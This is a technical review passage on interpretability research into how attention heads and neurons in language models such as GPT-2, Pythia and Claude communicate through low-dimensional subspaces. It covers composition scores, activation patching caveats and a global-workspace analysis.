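Merullo and colleagues tested their method on a task for which the communicating heads were already known. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should predict "Mary", the indirect object. Kevin Wang and colleagues had worked out in 2022 how GPT-2 small does this:

1. **Duplicate-token heads** detect that "John" has occurred before and mark the second "John" accordingly.
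2. **Inhibition heads** read this mark and write a signal at the last position.
3. **Mover heads** read the signal through their queries. It steers their attention away from "John", so they attend to "Mary" and copy it.

Merullo and colleagues looked at one example of each type of composition. They number layers and heads from zero, so head 9.9 is the tenth head of the tenth layer.

| Composition | Earlier head | Later head | Channel |
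|---|---|---|---|
| Query | Inhibition heads, such as 8.6 and 8.10 | Mover head 9.9 | One or two dimensions |
| Value | Duplicate-token head 3.0 | Inhibition head 7.9 | Two dimensions |
| Key | Previous-token head 4.11 | Induction head 5.5 | **None found** |

In head 8.6, for instance, one component's composition score with the mover head was five standard deviations above the average for that head's components.

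To see whether the model depends on these channels, Merullo and colleagues defined an inhibition score, which is the mover head's attention to the right name minus its attention to the first mention of the repeated one. The score is 1 if all the attention goes to "Mary" and −1 if it all goes to "John". Zeroing the single best-matching component of one inhibition head generally lowered the score by 7 to 14%, though zeroing the one in head 7.3 alone made little difference.

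These effects are modest, but each comes from deleting one of 64 components in one of four heads. A second experiment kept only one component per inhibition head. The average score fell from 0.7 to 0.3 when the best-matching components were kept, and to 0.04 when those with the largest singular values were kept instead. A component's singular value is therefore a poor guide to whether it carries this signal.

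### Switching the name that the model avoids

A single component writes along a line, so an experimenter can set its output to any point on that line. Merullo and colleagues replaced the whole output of head 8.10 with a multiple of one component's write direction. They used 200 sentences, half with the right name first and half with the repeated name first. Negative multiples made the mover head avoid whichever name came first, and positive multiples made it avoid the second. Doing the same with randomly chosen heads or with components outside the channel had no such effect.

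So the signal represents a position rather than a name. The replacement also discarded everything that head 8.10 had read from the sentence, which means that the mover head needs no information about "John" from head 8.10, only a signal indicating which of two positions to avoid. In terms of the previous section, the inhibition heads supply an address, and the mover head uses it to fetch the contents.

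Adding or removing the duplicate-token channel's two-dimensional signal at one of the names also changed which name the mover head avoided. In sequences of random tokens, the same two directions separated repeated tokens from new ones.

Pythia-160M, which is similar in size and has public training checkpoints, also has an inhibition head that communicates with a mover head mainly through one component. When Merullo and colleagues added this component to the weights of earlier checkpoints, inhibition strengthened, and when they subtracted it, inhibition weakened. However, they could study only one such pair in Pythia, and in GPT-2 they relied on a circuit that others had mapped.

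The channel for key composition may be missing because the heads have to pass too much information. One dimension is enough to signal which of two names to avoid, but an induction head has to match the current token with a record of the previous one, and a model would have trouble keeping about 50,000 possible tokens apart along one or two directions. Merullo and colleagues tested only one pair of heads, however, so other examples of key composition may turn out differently.

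### Longer lists crowd the channel

The same signal can indicate positions in a longer list. Merullo and colleagues gave GPT-2 small a list of objects to buy, followed by a shuffled list with one object missing, and asked it to name the missing object. They wrote 250 prompts for each list length from 3 to 20. The inhibition heads attended to the repeated objects, as they do to repeated names.

With three or more objects, changing one component moved the mover head's attention only to the first or last object. The researchers therefore varied three components together, one from head 7.9 and two from head 8.6, over a grid of 9,261 combinations. Each position in the list had its own wedge-shaped region of this three-dimensional space. Each added object brought a new wedge, and the wedges in the middle became narrower. At nine or ten objects they began to break up.

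Merullo and colleagues see this as a capacity limit, but they also showed that the model does not fully use the space it has. When they moved the signal into the region for the correct answer, accuracy on three objects rose from 64% to 86%. On eight objects it reached about 51%, roughly what the unmodified model achieves on four. The experimenters knew where the right answer was, whereas the model has to work it out. Three objects do not crowd the space, so many of the mistakes on short lists must come from sending the wrong signal. Larger models also do worse on longer lists, though more gradually, but nobody has shown that they use the same three-dimensional code.

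### Tracing signals on a single prompt

A composition score depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every text. Franco and Crovella wanted to know which components a head uses on a particular prompt. They applied SVD to the QK circuit, which splits the attention score between positions $i$ and $j$ into 64 terms:

$$s_{ij}=\sum_k (x_i^{\top}u_k)\,\sigma_k\,(v_k^{\top}x_j).$$

A term is large only if the vector at the reading position has a large component along $u_k$ and the vector at the source has a large component along $v_k$. To separate signal from noise, Franco and Crovella discard the largest set of terms that sums to zero or less. If the terms are 9, 5, 2, −1 and −2, they discard the last three and keep 9 and 5.

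They did this whenever a head put more than half of its attention on one token, and they usually kept 20 terms or fewer, often two or three. Unrelated text gave similarly small numbers, so the result does not depend on the indirect-object task. The number of terms also fits each head's function. Head 4.11, which finds the adjacent token, mainly uses one term, while head 3.0, which checks whether two tokens are identical, uses many.

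The terms Franco and Crovella keep define a small subspace, and projecting each earlier head's output onto it shows which heads wrote the signal. They select the smallest set of earlier heads that together supply at least 70% of the total, then repeat the process from those heads. This traces a circuit backwards after running the model only once. Starting from three mover heads and using 256 prompts, they recovered 69% of the heads in Kevin Wang's circuit, and 52% of the heads in their trace belonged to that circuit. Some of the others may be real discoveries, such as a head that attends to the verb and feeds two heads of the known circuit.

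Subtracting the signal on a traced connection made the model worse at the task in almost all the cases Franco and Crovella tested, and adding more of it made the model better. These interventions hardly changed the stream, with the cosine similarity between the vectors before and after generally above 0.999. However, the trace left out MLP layers, and they thought their noise rule might keep too many terms.

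Their next paper turned the search into a precise problem. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, look for the smallest subspace and the fewest earlier components such that the head would not have attended to a token if those components had not written to that subspace. The softmax function makes this hard to solve directly, so they replaced it with a linear quantity called relative attention. If position $i$ can read from $n$ positions, then

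$$r_{ij}=s_{ij}-\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{k\neq j}s_{ik}.$$

Relative attention is the score of one position minus the average score of the others. For scores of 3, 1 and 0, the first position has a relative attention of 2.5. Any position that gets more than an equal share of attention has positive relative attention. Reducing it to zero therefore guarantees that the position gets no more than an equal share, which makes the causal claim provable.

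Franco and Crovella again found small subspaces, and their circuits performed about as well as those from slower methods. They also found signals that coordinate many heads at once.

Relative attention can mislead in the other direction, because it may be positive for a position that gets little attention. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) introduced ACC++, which works with the real softmax weights. Its candidate signals are all pairs of an earlier component and a singular direction. The method ranks them by their estimated effect on the attention weight and removes them one at a time, starting with the largest, until the weight falls below a threshold. Models with rotary position encoding, such as Pythia, rotate queries and keys according to position, which had made it hard to assign a single QK matrix to each head. ACC++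 applies the rotation to the token vectors instead.

The new method produced much smaller circuits for the indirect-object task:

| Model | Connections per prompt, older method | Connections per prompt, ACC++ | Signals that passed the interpretation test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 639 | 154 | 63% |
| Pythia-160M | 354 | 147 | 50% |
| Gemma-2 2B | 7,086 | 215 | 31% |

Most of the remaining signals used a single singular direction. To test whether the signals were interpretable, a language model described each one from texts that strongly activated it. A judge model then tried to use the description to tell such texts from random ones, and the signal passed if the judge did significantly better than chance. Passing shows that the signal responds to something consistent, but the description may still be vague or partly wrong.

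In GPT-2, the circuits fell into two groups according to which name came first, while those in Pythia varied more with the wording. Mover head 9.9 received signals in nearly the same subspace for both name orders, but the signals pointed in opposing directions. This is what one would expect from the line that Merullo and colleagues found, where one side means "avoid the first name" and the other "avoid the second". The difference in sign can't fully explain the two groups, because Franco and colleagues ignored sign when they grouped circuits by the connections and directions they use. When the correct name came second, several heads marked it as the second item of a pair. When it came first, the circuit relied on more general cues about parallel structure.

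ACC++ does not explain why an MLP layer wrote a signal that a head used, and its threshold is a rule of thumb.

### Why singular vectors might match features

All these methods assume that a head's singular vectors correspond to features the model uses. SVD always produces perpendicular directions, whether or not the model's features are perpendicular, so the assumption needs some support.

Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, tested whether this alignment occurs in a toy model where the features can be observed directly. The model had to store 20 features in 10 dimensions and reconstruct them. Without an attention head, it arranged the features in ten opposite pairs. The researchers then added a head and trained it to attend when one chosen feature was present at the reading position and another at the source. After training,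 the head's QK matrix had one large singular value, and the two corresponding singular vectors lined up with the two chosen features. These features also became perpendicular to all the others. In a larger version with 100 features in 50 dimensions, a head learned 20 such pairs, and all of them lined up with its singular vectors.

They also proved a theorem about the simplest case. Let the columns of $X$ be the features that can occur at the reading position, and let $x_1$ be the one that matters to the head. After training, the left singular vector satisfies

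$$u_1\propto (XX^{\top})^{-1}x_1,$$

and a matching formula holds at the source. If the features are spread evenly in all directions, $XX^{\top}$ is a multiple of the identity matrix, and $u_1$ points exactly along $x_1$.

Otherwise the head's read direction tilts to compensate. Suppose there are only two features, $x_1=(1,0)$ and $x_2=(0.6,0.8)$. The formula gives $u_1=(0.8,-0.6)$, which is tilted away from $x_1$ so that it is perpendicular to $x_2$ and doesn't pick it up at all. The singular vector $u_1$ therefore detects $x_1$ well but only roughly matches its direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.8. When Franco and colleagues made the toy features about as uneven as they estimate GPT-2's to be, the average similarity stayed above 0.75.

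Nobody has an independent list of a real model's true features to compare with the singular vectors, so Franco and colleagues tested the match indirectly. If the two match, a few singular vectors should account for most of a head's preference for one token over others. For heads in Pythia-160M's indirect-object circuit, one to four singular vectors were typically enough by the end of training, while more were needed at the start. The pattern disappeared when the researchers rotated the singular vectors at random but kept the singular values, so a few dominant singular values can't explain it.

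This is good evidence that training gives the singular directions a special role, at least in the heads examined. It doesn't show that each direction is one feature. The toy model also rests on the assumption that heads respond to specific pairs of features. When a head had more pairs to detect than dimensions, some features had to share dimensions, though most singular vectors still matched a single feature.

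### Can a patch create the channel it seems to find?

Researchers often test a direction by patching it. They run a model on one text, replace the part of its activations along that direction with the value from another text, and check whether the prediction changes accordingly. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that a patch can succeed even when the model does not normally use the direction.

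Their simplest example is a network with three hidden units. An input $x$ produces the hidden vector $(x,0,x)$, and the output is twice the second unit plus the third, which equals $x$. Only the third unit carries the signal, because the first is disconnected from the output and the second is dormant, meaning it could affect the output but is always zero.

If we take an input of 1 and patch in the value from an input of 5 along the direction (1, 1, 0), the hidden vector changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch has used variation in the disconnected unit to switch on the dormant one, which makes it look as if the direction carried the input. Removing a direction can mislead in the same way. Deleting the part of (1, 0, 1) that lies along (1, 1, 0) gives (0.5, −0.5, 1), and the output falls to zero.

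Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. They used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching it has the desired effect. They trained one direction in the residual stream and another inside an MLP layer between the inhibition and mover heads, where the original analysis of the circuit had found no significant contribution. They then measured how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. A 100% reduction means that the model on average favors neither name, and a larger reduction means that it favors the wrong one.

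| Patch | Reduction in preference | Predictions that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP layer | **46.7%** | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching the whole MLP layer slightly helped the model, but patching one direction inside it did a lot of damage. Most of this effect depended on a part of the direction that the layer's output matrix maps to zero. Makelov and colleagues expect such effects to be common, because an MLP layer between two communicating heads reads their signal from the stream. Its neurons therefore vary with the signal, even though at least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on the layer's output. They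 consider patches in the residual stream less prone to the problem.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) rejected the word "illusion", arguing that such directions are facts about how networks represent information and that a flip rate of 4.2% is too low to count as finding anything. Makelov and colleagues had already defended their measure on the grounds that several components usually contribute to a prediction, so one that shifts the model halfway matters even if it rarely flips the answer.

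Wu and colleagues also applied the test for disconnected parts to the third unit of the toy network, which everyone agrees carries the signal. Without the disconnected part of that direction, the patch from 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the test rejects the correct direction. But Wu and colleagues did not rescale what remained of the direction to unit length. If one does, the patch gives 5, but so does the same patch for the misleading direction (1, 1, 0). The toy network has only one output, so only one direction in its hidden layer affects that output. Both directions reduce to that one when their disconnected parts are removed, so the test rejects both without rescaling and accepts both with it. The comparison in GPT-2's MLP layer doesn't have this defect, because that layer has 768 outputs.

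The most recent contribution offers a simpler check. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) compare the effect of patching a direction with that of patching the whole vector at the same place. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the two vectors, $g$ the sensitivity of the output to each dimension, and $P$ the projection onto the patched directions. For small changes,

$$g^{\top}\Delta=g^{\top}P\Delta+g^{\top}(I-P)\Delta.$$

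Part of a vector can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposing effect. If the whole vector has an effect of 100 and one direction has an effect of 140, the remaining directions must contribute −40. A larger effect does not mean that the direction isolates the signal more cleanly.

Tanyel and Ayvaz found that the usual training objective for distributed alignment search favours such directions because it rewards larger effects. In the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B, a learned direction just before the output had three times the effect of replacing the entire input. When they trained directions to match the effect of the whole vector instead, most of the excess disappeared.

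By this standard, part of the effect of the learned direction in the stream probably comes from training, since that effect is 140.7%, compared with 123.6% for the whole stream. Merullo and colleagues knew of the objection, and when they patched their inhibition channel they got 97.5%, with 35% of predictions flipped. They compared the 97.5% with the −8% in the first row of the table, but that figure is for an MLP layer. The whole residual stream is a better reference. If the two sets of prompts are comparable, the channel's effect is smaller than the whole stream's, at roughly four fifths of it.

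Their method is also less prone to the problem, because it takes directions from the weights of the head that writes the signal and never trains them to have a large effect. In the toy network, the writing layer has only one write direction, (1, 0, 1), so the method would not produce (1, 1, 0). The objection applies more strongly to their scaling experiments, which set the components to values between −100 and 100, some of which the model may never generate by itself.

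## Maps of the whole model and signals that many components read

Researchers found the channels described so far by starting from a known task and working back to the heads that perform it. This approach doesn't show how typical such channels are of a whole model, or how many other components read the same directions.

A private link is a subspace that carries signals from one component to one or a few others, while a broadcast uses directions that many components read. The inhibition signal in GPT-2 small falls between the two, because several mover heads read it.

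The weights alone reveal the channels between components, but measuring how much those channels are used requires running the model. For example, a neuron may write along a direction that a later head reads, but if the neuron is never active on ordinary text, nothing passes through that channel.

### Scoring every pair

Wang's communication map shows the channels that the weights permit in seven models: GPT-2 small, medium and large, GPT-Neo-125M, Pythia-160M, Pythia-2.8B and Pythia-6.9B. It includes every attention head and neuron, as well as the embedding and unembedding matrices. For each pair of a writer and a later reader, Wang calculates the composition score, which he calls the "coupling coefficient". GPT-2 small has about 630 million such pairs, nearly all of them between neurons, and Pythia-6.9B has 130 billion. By rearranging the matrix products, Wang can score every pair on one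 consumer graphics card in 15 seconds for GPT-2 small and 11 minutes for Pythia-6.9B.

The squared score is a weighted average:

$$C^2=\sum_{k,l}p_k\,q_l\cos^2\theta_{kl}.$$

$\theta_{kl}$ is the angle between the reader's $k$-th read direction and the writer's $l$-th write direction. The weight $p_k$ is the share of the reader's total squared strength that lies in direction $k$, and $q_l$ is the writer's share in direction $l$. Under a random rotation of either component, each squared cosine averages $1/d$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions of the stream. Each set of weights sums to one, so $C^2$ also averages exactly $1/d$, whatever the strengths are. In GPT-2 small, this chance level is 1/768.

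The chance variation of $C^2$ around $1/d$ does depend on the strengths, and Wang derives an exact formula for this too. Each pair then gets a score $z$, the number of standard deviations its $C^2$ lies above or below $1/d$. Wang calls pairs "super-coupled" if $z$ is at least 2 and "avoidant" if it is −2 or less.

The table shows the percentage of head pairs above and below chance by these thresholds:

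| Model | Key composition, above / below | Query composition, above / below | Value composition, above / below |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, untrained | 2 / 2 | 2 / 2 | 2 / 2 |
| GPT-2 small, trained | **55 / 34** | 61 / 27 | 25 / **65** |
| Pythia-160M, untrained | 3 / 2 | 3 / 2 | 3 / 2 |
| After 1,000 steps | 61 / 0 | 73 / 0 | 15 / 7 |
| After 4,000 steps | 48 / 17 | 66 / 8 | 22 / 45 |
| After 143,000 steps (final) | 50 / 27 | 65 / 16 | 21 / 63 |
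| Pythia-6.9B, trained | 84 / 4 | 50 / 10 | 31 / 50 |

The untrained models are at chance, as expected. Training first raises the coupling between heads, and most of the avoidance develops later. The order is the same in Pythia-2.8B. Value composition ends up mostly below chance in all seven models, which fits the earlier finding by Elhage and colleagues that removing value composition from a two-layer model did little harm. Wang leaves open why this happens.

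### How large are these departures from chance?

The thresholds are very sensitive. Wang reports a $z$ of 15.7 for the link from head 4.7 to head 8.10 in GPT-2 small. A perpendicular pair with the same strengths would have a $z$ of −36, so one standard deviation is only 1/36 of the chance level. A $z$ of 15.7 therefore means the squared score is about 44% above chance, and the score itself is 0.043, compared with 0.036 at chance.

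The median avoidant pair for key composition in GPT-2 small has a $z$ of −8. If its spread is similar, its squared score is about 22% below chance, so the two heads still have most of the overlap that random heads would have. "Avoidant" therefore does not mean that the heads are cut off from each other.

A pair of heads can also score high without a dedicated connection between them. Suppose that all the heads of GPT-2 small used the same 700 of the stream's 768 dimensions and were otherwise oriented at random. Their squared scores would average 1/700, about 10% above 1/768. Given the spread above, that difference is 3.5 standard deviations, so most pairs would count as super-coupled even though no two heads were specifically matched. Training certainly organises the stream, but much of the 55% could arise because heads in general use some directions more than others.

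Wang therefore uses a stricter test to pick out individual links. It compares each pair with other pairs of the same type at the same distance in layers, and keeps those that score far above what is typical for their group. In GPT-2 small, the test keeps 1,051 of 28,512 candidate links between heads, and at most 5% of those are expected to be false discoveries.

### Broadcasts and private wires in GPT-2 small

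The token embedding is the clearest broadcast in Wang's map. Heads and neurons in every layer read it more strongly than chance, and for neurons the tendency grows with depth. The share of neurons above chance exceeds the share below by 8 percentage points in the first layer and by 88 in the last. Far fewer components read the matrix of position vectors. The heads in the second and third layers read it strongly, but almost all other heads are below chance.

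Heads in the first two layers mostly act as broadcasters, meaning that many later heads read what they write. First-layer heads couple strongly to the last two layers and the unembedding, but their coupling to the six or seven layers right after them is below chance. Links between distant layers are common in general. The selected links span a median of five layers, compared with four for all possible pairs.

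Neurons have the most private links. The score for two neurons is the absolute cosine between one's write direction and the other's read direction. Among 623 million random pairs, we would expect none to score above 0.23. GPT-2 small has 78,861 pairs above that value, including 2,066 above 0.5, which Wang calls wires. On ordinary text, the activity of wired neurons has a median correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.03 for random pairs. This is one of the few places where Wang measures activity as well as channels, although correlated neurons may also be responding to the same third signal.

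### Why earlier scores looked noisy

Merullo and colleagues found that composition scores for whole heads did not reliably distinguish known pairs from random ones. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, blame the weighting by singular values, which lets a few strong directions dominate the score. They ignore strength and measure only how much two subspaces overlap:

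$$\mathrm{PK}=\sum_{i=1}^{64}\cos^2\theta_i.$$

The angles $\theta_i$ are the principal angles between the subspaces. The first is the angle between the closest pair of directions, one from each subspace, the second is the angle between the closest pair perpendicular to those, and so on. If two 64-dimensional subspaces share ten directions and are otherwise perpendicular, their projection kernel is 10. For two random 64-dimensional subspaces in a 768-dimensional stream, it averages 64²/768, or about 5.3.

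Yamagiwa and colleagues ranked the head pairs of GPT-2 small by each measure and checked whether heads with known roles appeared near the top. They scored each ranking by the area under its precision-recall curve, an area that can range from 0 to 1. A quarter of the heads had known roles, so an uninformative ranking would score roughly 0.25. The projection kernel averaged 0.395 and the composition score 0.265. The projection kernel also did better on average in two other small models, BLOOM-560M and Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct. Its top pairs in GPT-2 small included links from inhibition head 8.10 to mover heads and from previous-token heads to induction heads, but it missed some known links, such as those from duplicate-token heads to the keys of inhibition heads.

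Wang's formula for the spread helps explain the improvement. If two heads each have 64 equally strong directions, their squared composition score varies by chance by about 2% of its average. If each has only four strong directions, it varies by about 35%. A raw score 35% above average is therefore unremarkable for the second pair but 17 standard deviations above average for the first. As a result, many of the top pairs in a ranking of raw scores are there by chance, because their heads have a few dominant directions. The projection kernel treats all 64 directions equally, so the chance spread is the same for every pair.

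This can't be the whole explanation, because Wang's graph recovers the induction circuit without correcting for each pair's spread. Within each group of pairs with the same type and layer distance, the graph still ranks pairs by the ordinary composition score, because standardising doesn't change their order.

On Wang's map, head 4.11, the previous-token head, is the strongest key-composition writer into each of the five induction heads. For one of these heads, however, Merullo and colleagues found no one- or two-dimensional channel from 4.11. If the link is spread over many dimensions, it should be easier to see in a score for the whole head than in such narrow channels.

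Wang also prepares the weights differently, first folding most of layer normalisation into them, which removes a direction that components can write to but not read from. Yamagiwa and colleagues report that this kind of preparation changes composition scores substantially, so it may explain part of the difference between studies. Recovering the induction circuit is also an easier test than separating every known pair from random ones. Wang does not report how many links of the indirect-object circuit pass the selection.

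The two measures agree well across all pairs in GPT-2 small, with rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.89. Among pairs in the top 3% by either measure, the correlations drop to between −0.25 and 0.19. A diagram of a model's strongest links therefore depends heavily on the choice of measure.

### A hub that may have little to do

The projection kernel also identifies head 4.7 in GPT-2 small as a hub. Many earlier heads write into the subspace it reads its values from, and many later heads read the subspace it writes to. Yamagiwa and colleagues found that, at each token position, this head mostly attends to that same position.

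The weights suggest that head 4.7 acts as a relay, but any information it reads at its own position is already in the residual stream there, where later heads can read it directly. The head may rewrite that information along directions that later heads can read more easily, or it may add almost nothing. Yamagiwa and colleagues say further analysis is needed to separate the head's contribution from what the stream already carries.

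### Removing a community of heads

Wang used a standard algorithm to divide the graph of GPT-2 small's heads into communities, groups of heads with more links to one another than one would expect. The algorithm found five, each spanning at least eight of the twelve layers. One community of 30 heads contained all five heads that Wang had identified as induction heads from their behaviour, and two of the three mover heads from the indirect-object circuit.

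To test this community, Wang gave the model a block of 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy, which the model can predict only by copying the first block. The induction gain, which is the average loss on the first block minus the average loss on the second, was 12.40 nats in the intact model. Wang then replaced the output of chosen heads with its average value, so that the output no longer carried information about the text.

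| Heads disabled in GPT-2 small | Copying lost | Median for matched random heads | Rise in loss on ordinary text (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five induction heads | 60.8% | 0.5% | 0.09 |
| The other 25 heads of the community | 72.9% | 2.8% | 0.31 |
| All 30 | **94.7%** | 1.9% | 0.51 |

The second row is the most informative because removing the rest of the community destroyed most of the copying, even though the induction heads were still there. Removing the induction heads should do more damage than removing random groups of heads, which rarely include them. The map had grouped the induction heads with others that copying depends on, such as head 4.11. That head accounts for only 1.9% of the gain on its own and the other 24 for 13.5%, so these heads can largely substitute for one another.

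Wang disabled only this community because its function was known. Disabling the other four would have shown whether copying depends on this one in particular. The result held up well in GPT-2 medium, where a community of 47 heads accounted for 93.4% of copying and matched random heads for 2.0%. It is harder to interpret elsewhere:

- **GPT-2 large:** the community contains 184 heads, and random groups of that size already destroy 20 to 24% of copying.
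- **Pythia-2.8B:** the community contains 443 of the model's 1,024 heads. Disabling it destroys 97.1% of copying, against 2.9% for equally many heads from outside it, but no separate group with the same number of heads in each layer exists for comparison.
- **GPT-Neo-125M:** random heads matched by layer destroy 97.1% of copying, so the experiment shows nothing about the community. Wang treats this model as a caveat.

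### Two directions that copying depends on

The same weights can also show which directions have the most users. Wang adds up the reading and writing of all heads, together with the embedding and unembedding matrices:

$$S=\sum_X\frac{XX^{\top}}{\mathrm{tr}(XX^{\top})}.$$

Each $X$ is one of these matrices, and dividing by the trace gives each equal weight. The leading eigenvectors of $S$ are the directions that the components jointly use most, so they are natural candidates for broadcasts. From the top ten, Wang picks the two that carry the most positional information relative to token information, because induction relies on the order of tokens.

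For GPT-2 this requires only the weights. Pythia has no matrix of position vectors, so Wang estimates one by running the model on random tokens and averaging the stream at each position. The selection for Pythia therefore depends partly on activations.

Wang then deleted both directions from the stream before every layer and before the final prediction. For comparison, the table also shows the effect of deleting the two directions along which the stream varies most on ordinary text.

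| Model | Copying lost, Wang's directions | Rise in text loss (nats) | Copying lost, most variable directions | Rise in text loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 92.3% | 1.6 | 87.4% | 7.0 |
| GPT-2 medium | 82.5% | 3.4 | 88.5% | 7.7 |
| GPT-2 large | 81.8% | **1.3** | 86.6% | 3.4 |
| Pythia-160M | 95.8% | 8.1 | 42.0% | 3.8 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 85.9% | **9.7** | 78.0% | 7.2 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 89.5% | 8.6 | 84.5% | 8.2 |

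Deleting two random directions destroyed at most 3% of copying in these models. Wang left out GPT-Neo, where random deletions destroyed 60 to 98%.

In Pythia, the damage is too general to be strong evidence about copying. The loss rises by 8 to 10 nats above its normal level, which leaves the model about as bad at predicting text as guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens (a loss of 10.8 nats), or worse, so it would fail almost any test. In Pythia-6.9B, Wang's plane also contains a direction close to one in the plane of most variable directions, with a cosine of 0.83. In both of the larger Pythia models, the two methods do similar damage to copying and to ordinary text.

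The deletion is more selective in the GPT-2 models, but it still does substantial damage. A 1.6-nat rise in loss multiplies perplexity by five. Some of that rise comes from losing the ability to copy, because copying also helps with ordinary text. But disabling the 30-head community removed slightly more copying and raised loss by only 0.51 nats, so most of the 1.6 nats probably reflects damage to other abilities.

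Wang points out that in GPT-2 small, deleting the two directions raises the loss on the first random block only from 12.56 to 12.84 nats, but raises the loss on the second block, which repeats the first, from 0.25 to 11.89. The model therefore stopped benefiting from the repetition. The test shows little about the model's other abilities, because they can't help it predict random tokens. Even the intact model does worse on the first block than uniform guessing.

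Cutting off a broadcast would cause widespread damage because many components would lose a signal at once, but so could disturbing the scale of the stream or giving later layers inputs unlike those they normally receive. The experiment establishes that copying in GPT-2 needs something in these two directions. Showing that they carry a positional signal would require changing that signal and checking that the heads' attention moved accordingly, as Merullo and colleagues did with their inhibition channel.

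### The Jacobian lens

A broadcast can also move through many directions, with different ones in use at different times. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) looked for such a system in Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5. They borrowed the idea from neuroscience's global workspace theory, in which information becomes available to many specialised processes at once when it enters a shared workspace.

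Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change to the stream at one layer affects what the model may say later. For layer $\ell$, they calculate the average

$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}_{t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

over 1,000 texts. Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the final stream at the same or a later position. The matrix of derivatives is called a Jacobian. To read a vector $h_\ell$, they apply this average and then the model's usual last steps:

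$$\mathrm{lens}(h_\ell)=\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

The result is a ranking of tokens that the vector makes the model more likely to output, now or later. When Sonnet 4.5 processes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing the "spider" direction with the one for "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6.

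Each row of $W_UJ_\ell$ is a lens vector, a direction in the stream associated with one token. There are more tokens than dimensions, so any state of the stream can be written as a weighted sum of these vectors. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the workspace, which they call the J-space, as the states that are weighted sums of a few lens vectors, usually no more than 25, with positive weights.

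On a scale where 0 is the first layer and 100 the last, the workspace operates from about layer 38 to layer 92. The lens mostly shows noise in earlier layers and the next token in later ones. Within the workspace's range, about 25 lens vectors are active at a typical position. They never account for more than 10% of the stream's variance beyond what the same number of random directions would explain, so most of what the stream carries lies outside the workspace.

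There are more active vectors than separate ideas. When the model read a long list of unrelated words, only about six of them appeared near the top of the lens at any comma across all workspace layers, and only one or two in a single layer. With a list of animals, nearly the whole category appeared after a few items, including animals the model had not read yet, because the lens vectors were mostly representing the category itself.

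### How widely do components read the workspace?

To test whether later layers respond especially strongly to the workspace, Gurnee and colleagues fed lens vectors into the next MLP layer and measured the size of its output. They divided this by the typical output size for a random vector of the same length. The ratio was about 1 in the early layers and rose to roughly 10 within the workspace. It stayed near 1 throughout for the directions that individual neurons write along.

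A large output can come from one reader or many. One neuron that contributes 10 (a private link) would produce an output of the same size as 100 neurons that each contribute 1 in perpendicular directions (a broadcast). Gurnee and colleagues also examined connections to individual neurons, and report that directions aligned with the workspace have broader as well as stronger connections.

Part of this result may follow from how the lens vectors are constructed. Suppose a token's score depends on two directions in the stream, and the next MLP layer makes the second direction's effect on the score ten times as large as the first's. The gradient of the score is then (1, 10), so the lens vector points almost entirely along the amplified direction. The construction does not guarantee a high ratio, since the ratio is low in early layers. Still, random directions and neuron outputs are weak comparisons,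 because neither was chosen for its effect on later layers.

To study how signals travel between positions, Gurnee and colleagues looked for heads whose OV circuits amplify lens vectors and keep them distinguishable. They selected the best 1% of heads in the workspace layers. As a control, they applied the same random rotation to all the lens vectors, which preserves the angles between them. No heads carried the rotated vectors nearly as well.

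They then disabled the selected heads. In the worst-affected layers, 67% of the top 25 tokens in the lens stayed there, compared with 86% after disabling random heads from the same layers. The model's most likely next token changed at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for the random heads. The effect on reports about the workspace was larger. The researchers added a lens vector to the stream at an earlier position and asked the model what it detected. It named the concept 54% of the time with the selected heads intact and 9% of the time without them. This is direct evidence that these heads carry information that the model uses elsewhere.

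### One signal with several uses

The most direct test of broadcasting is whether different computations can use the same signal. Gurnee and colleagues replaced the lens vector for France with the one for China in prompts about a country's capital, language and continent. The model answered each question as if it were about China. They extended the test to 16 questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, making the same replacement whatever the question.

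The answer changed as intended in 76 of 192 cases, and doubling the strength of the replacement raised this to 101. Countries worked best, at 42 of 48, while numbers failed in all 48 cases at normal strength. Most failures involved concepts that were already weak in the lens. The model may handle small numbers outside the workspace or represent them along directions that the lens misses.

The lens has one vector per token, so it can miss concepts that need several tokens, such as "photosynthesis", or split them into fragments. It also lists concepts without showing how they relate. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge both limitations and say that the apparent silence of the early layers could be a fault of the lens. They have not worked out how information gets into the workspace.

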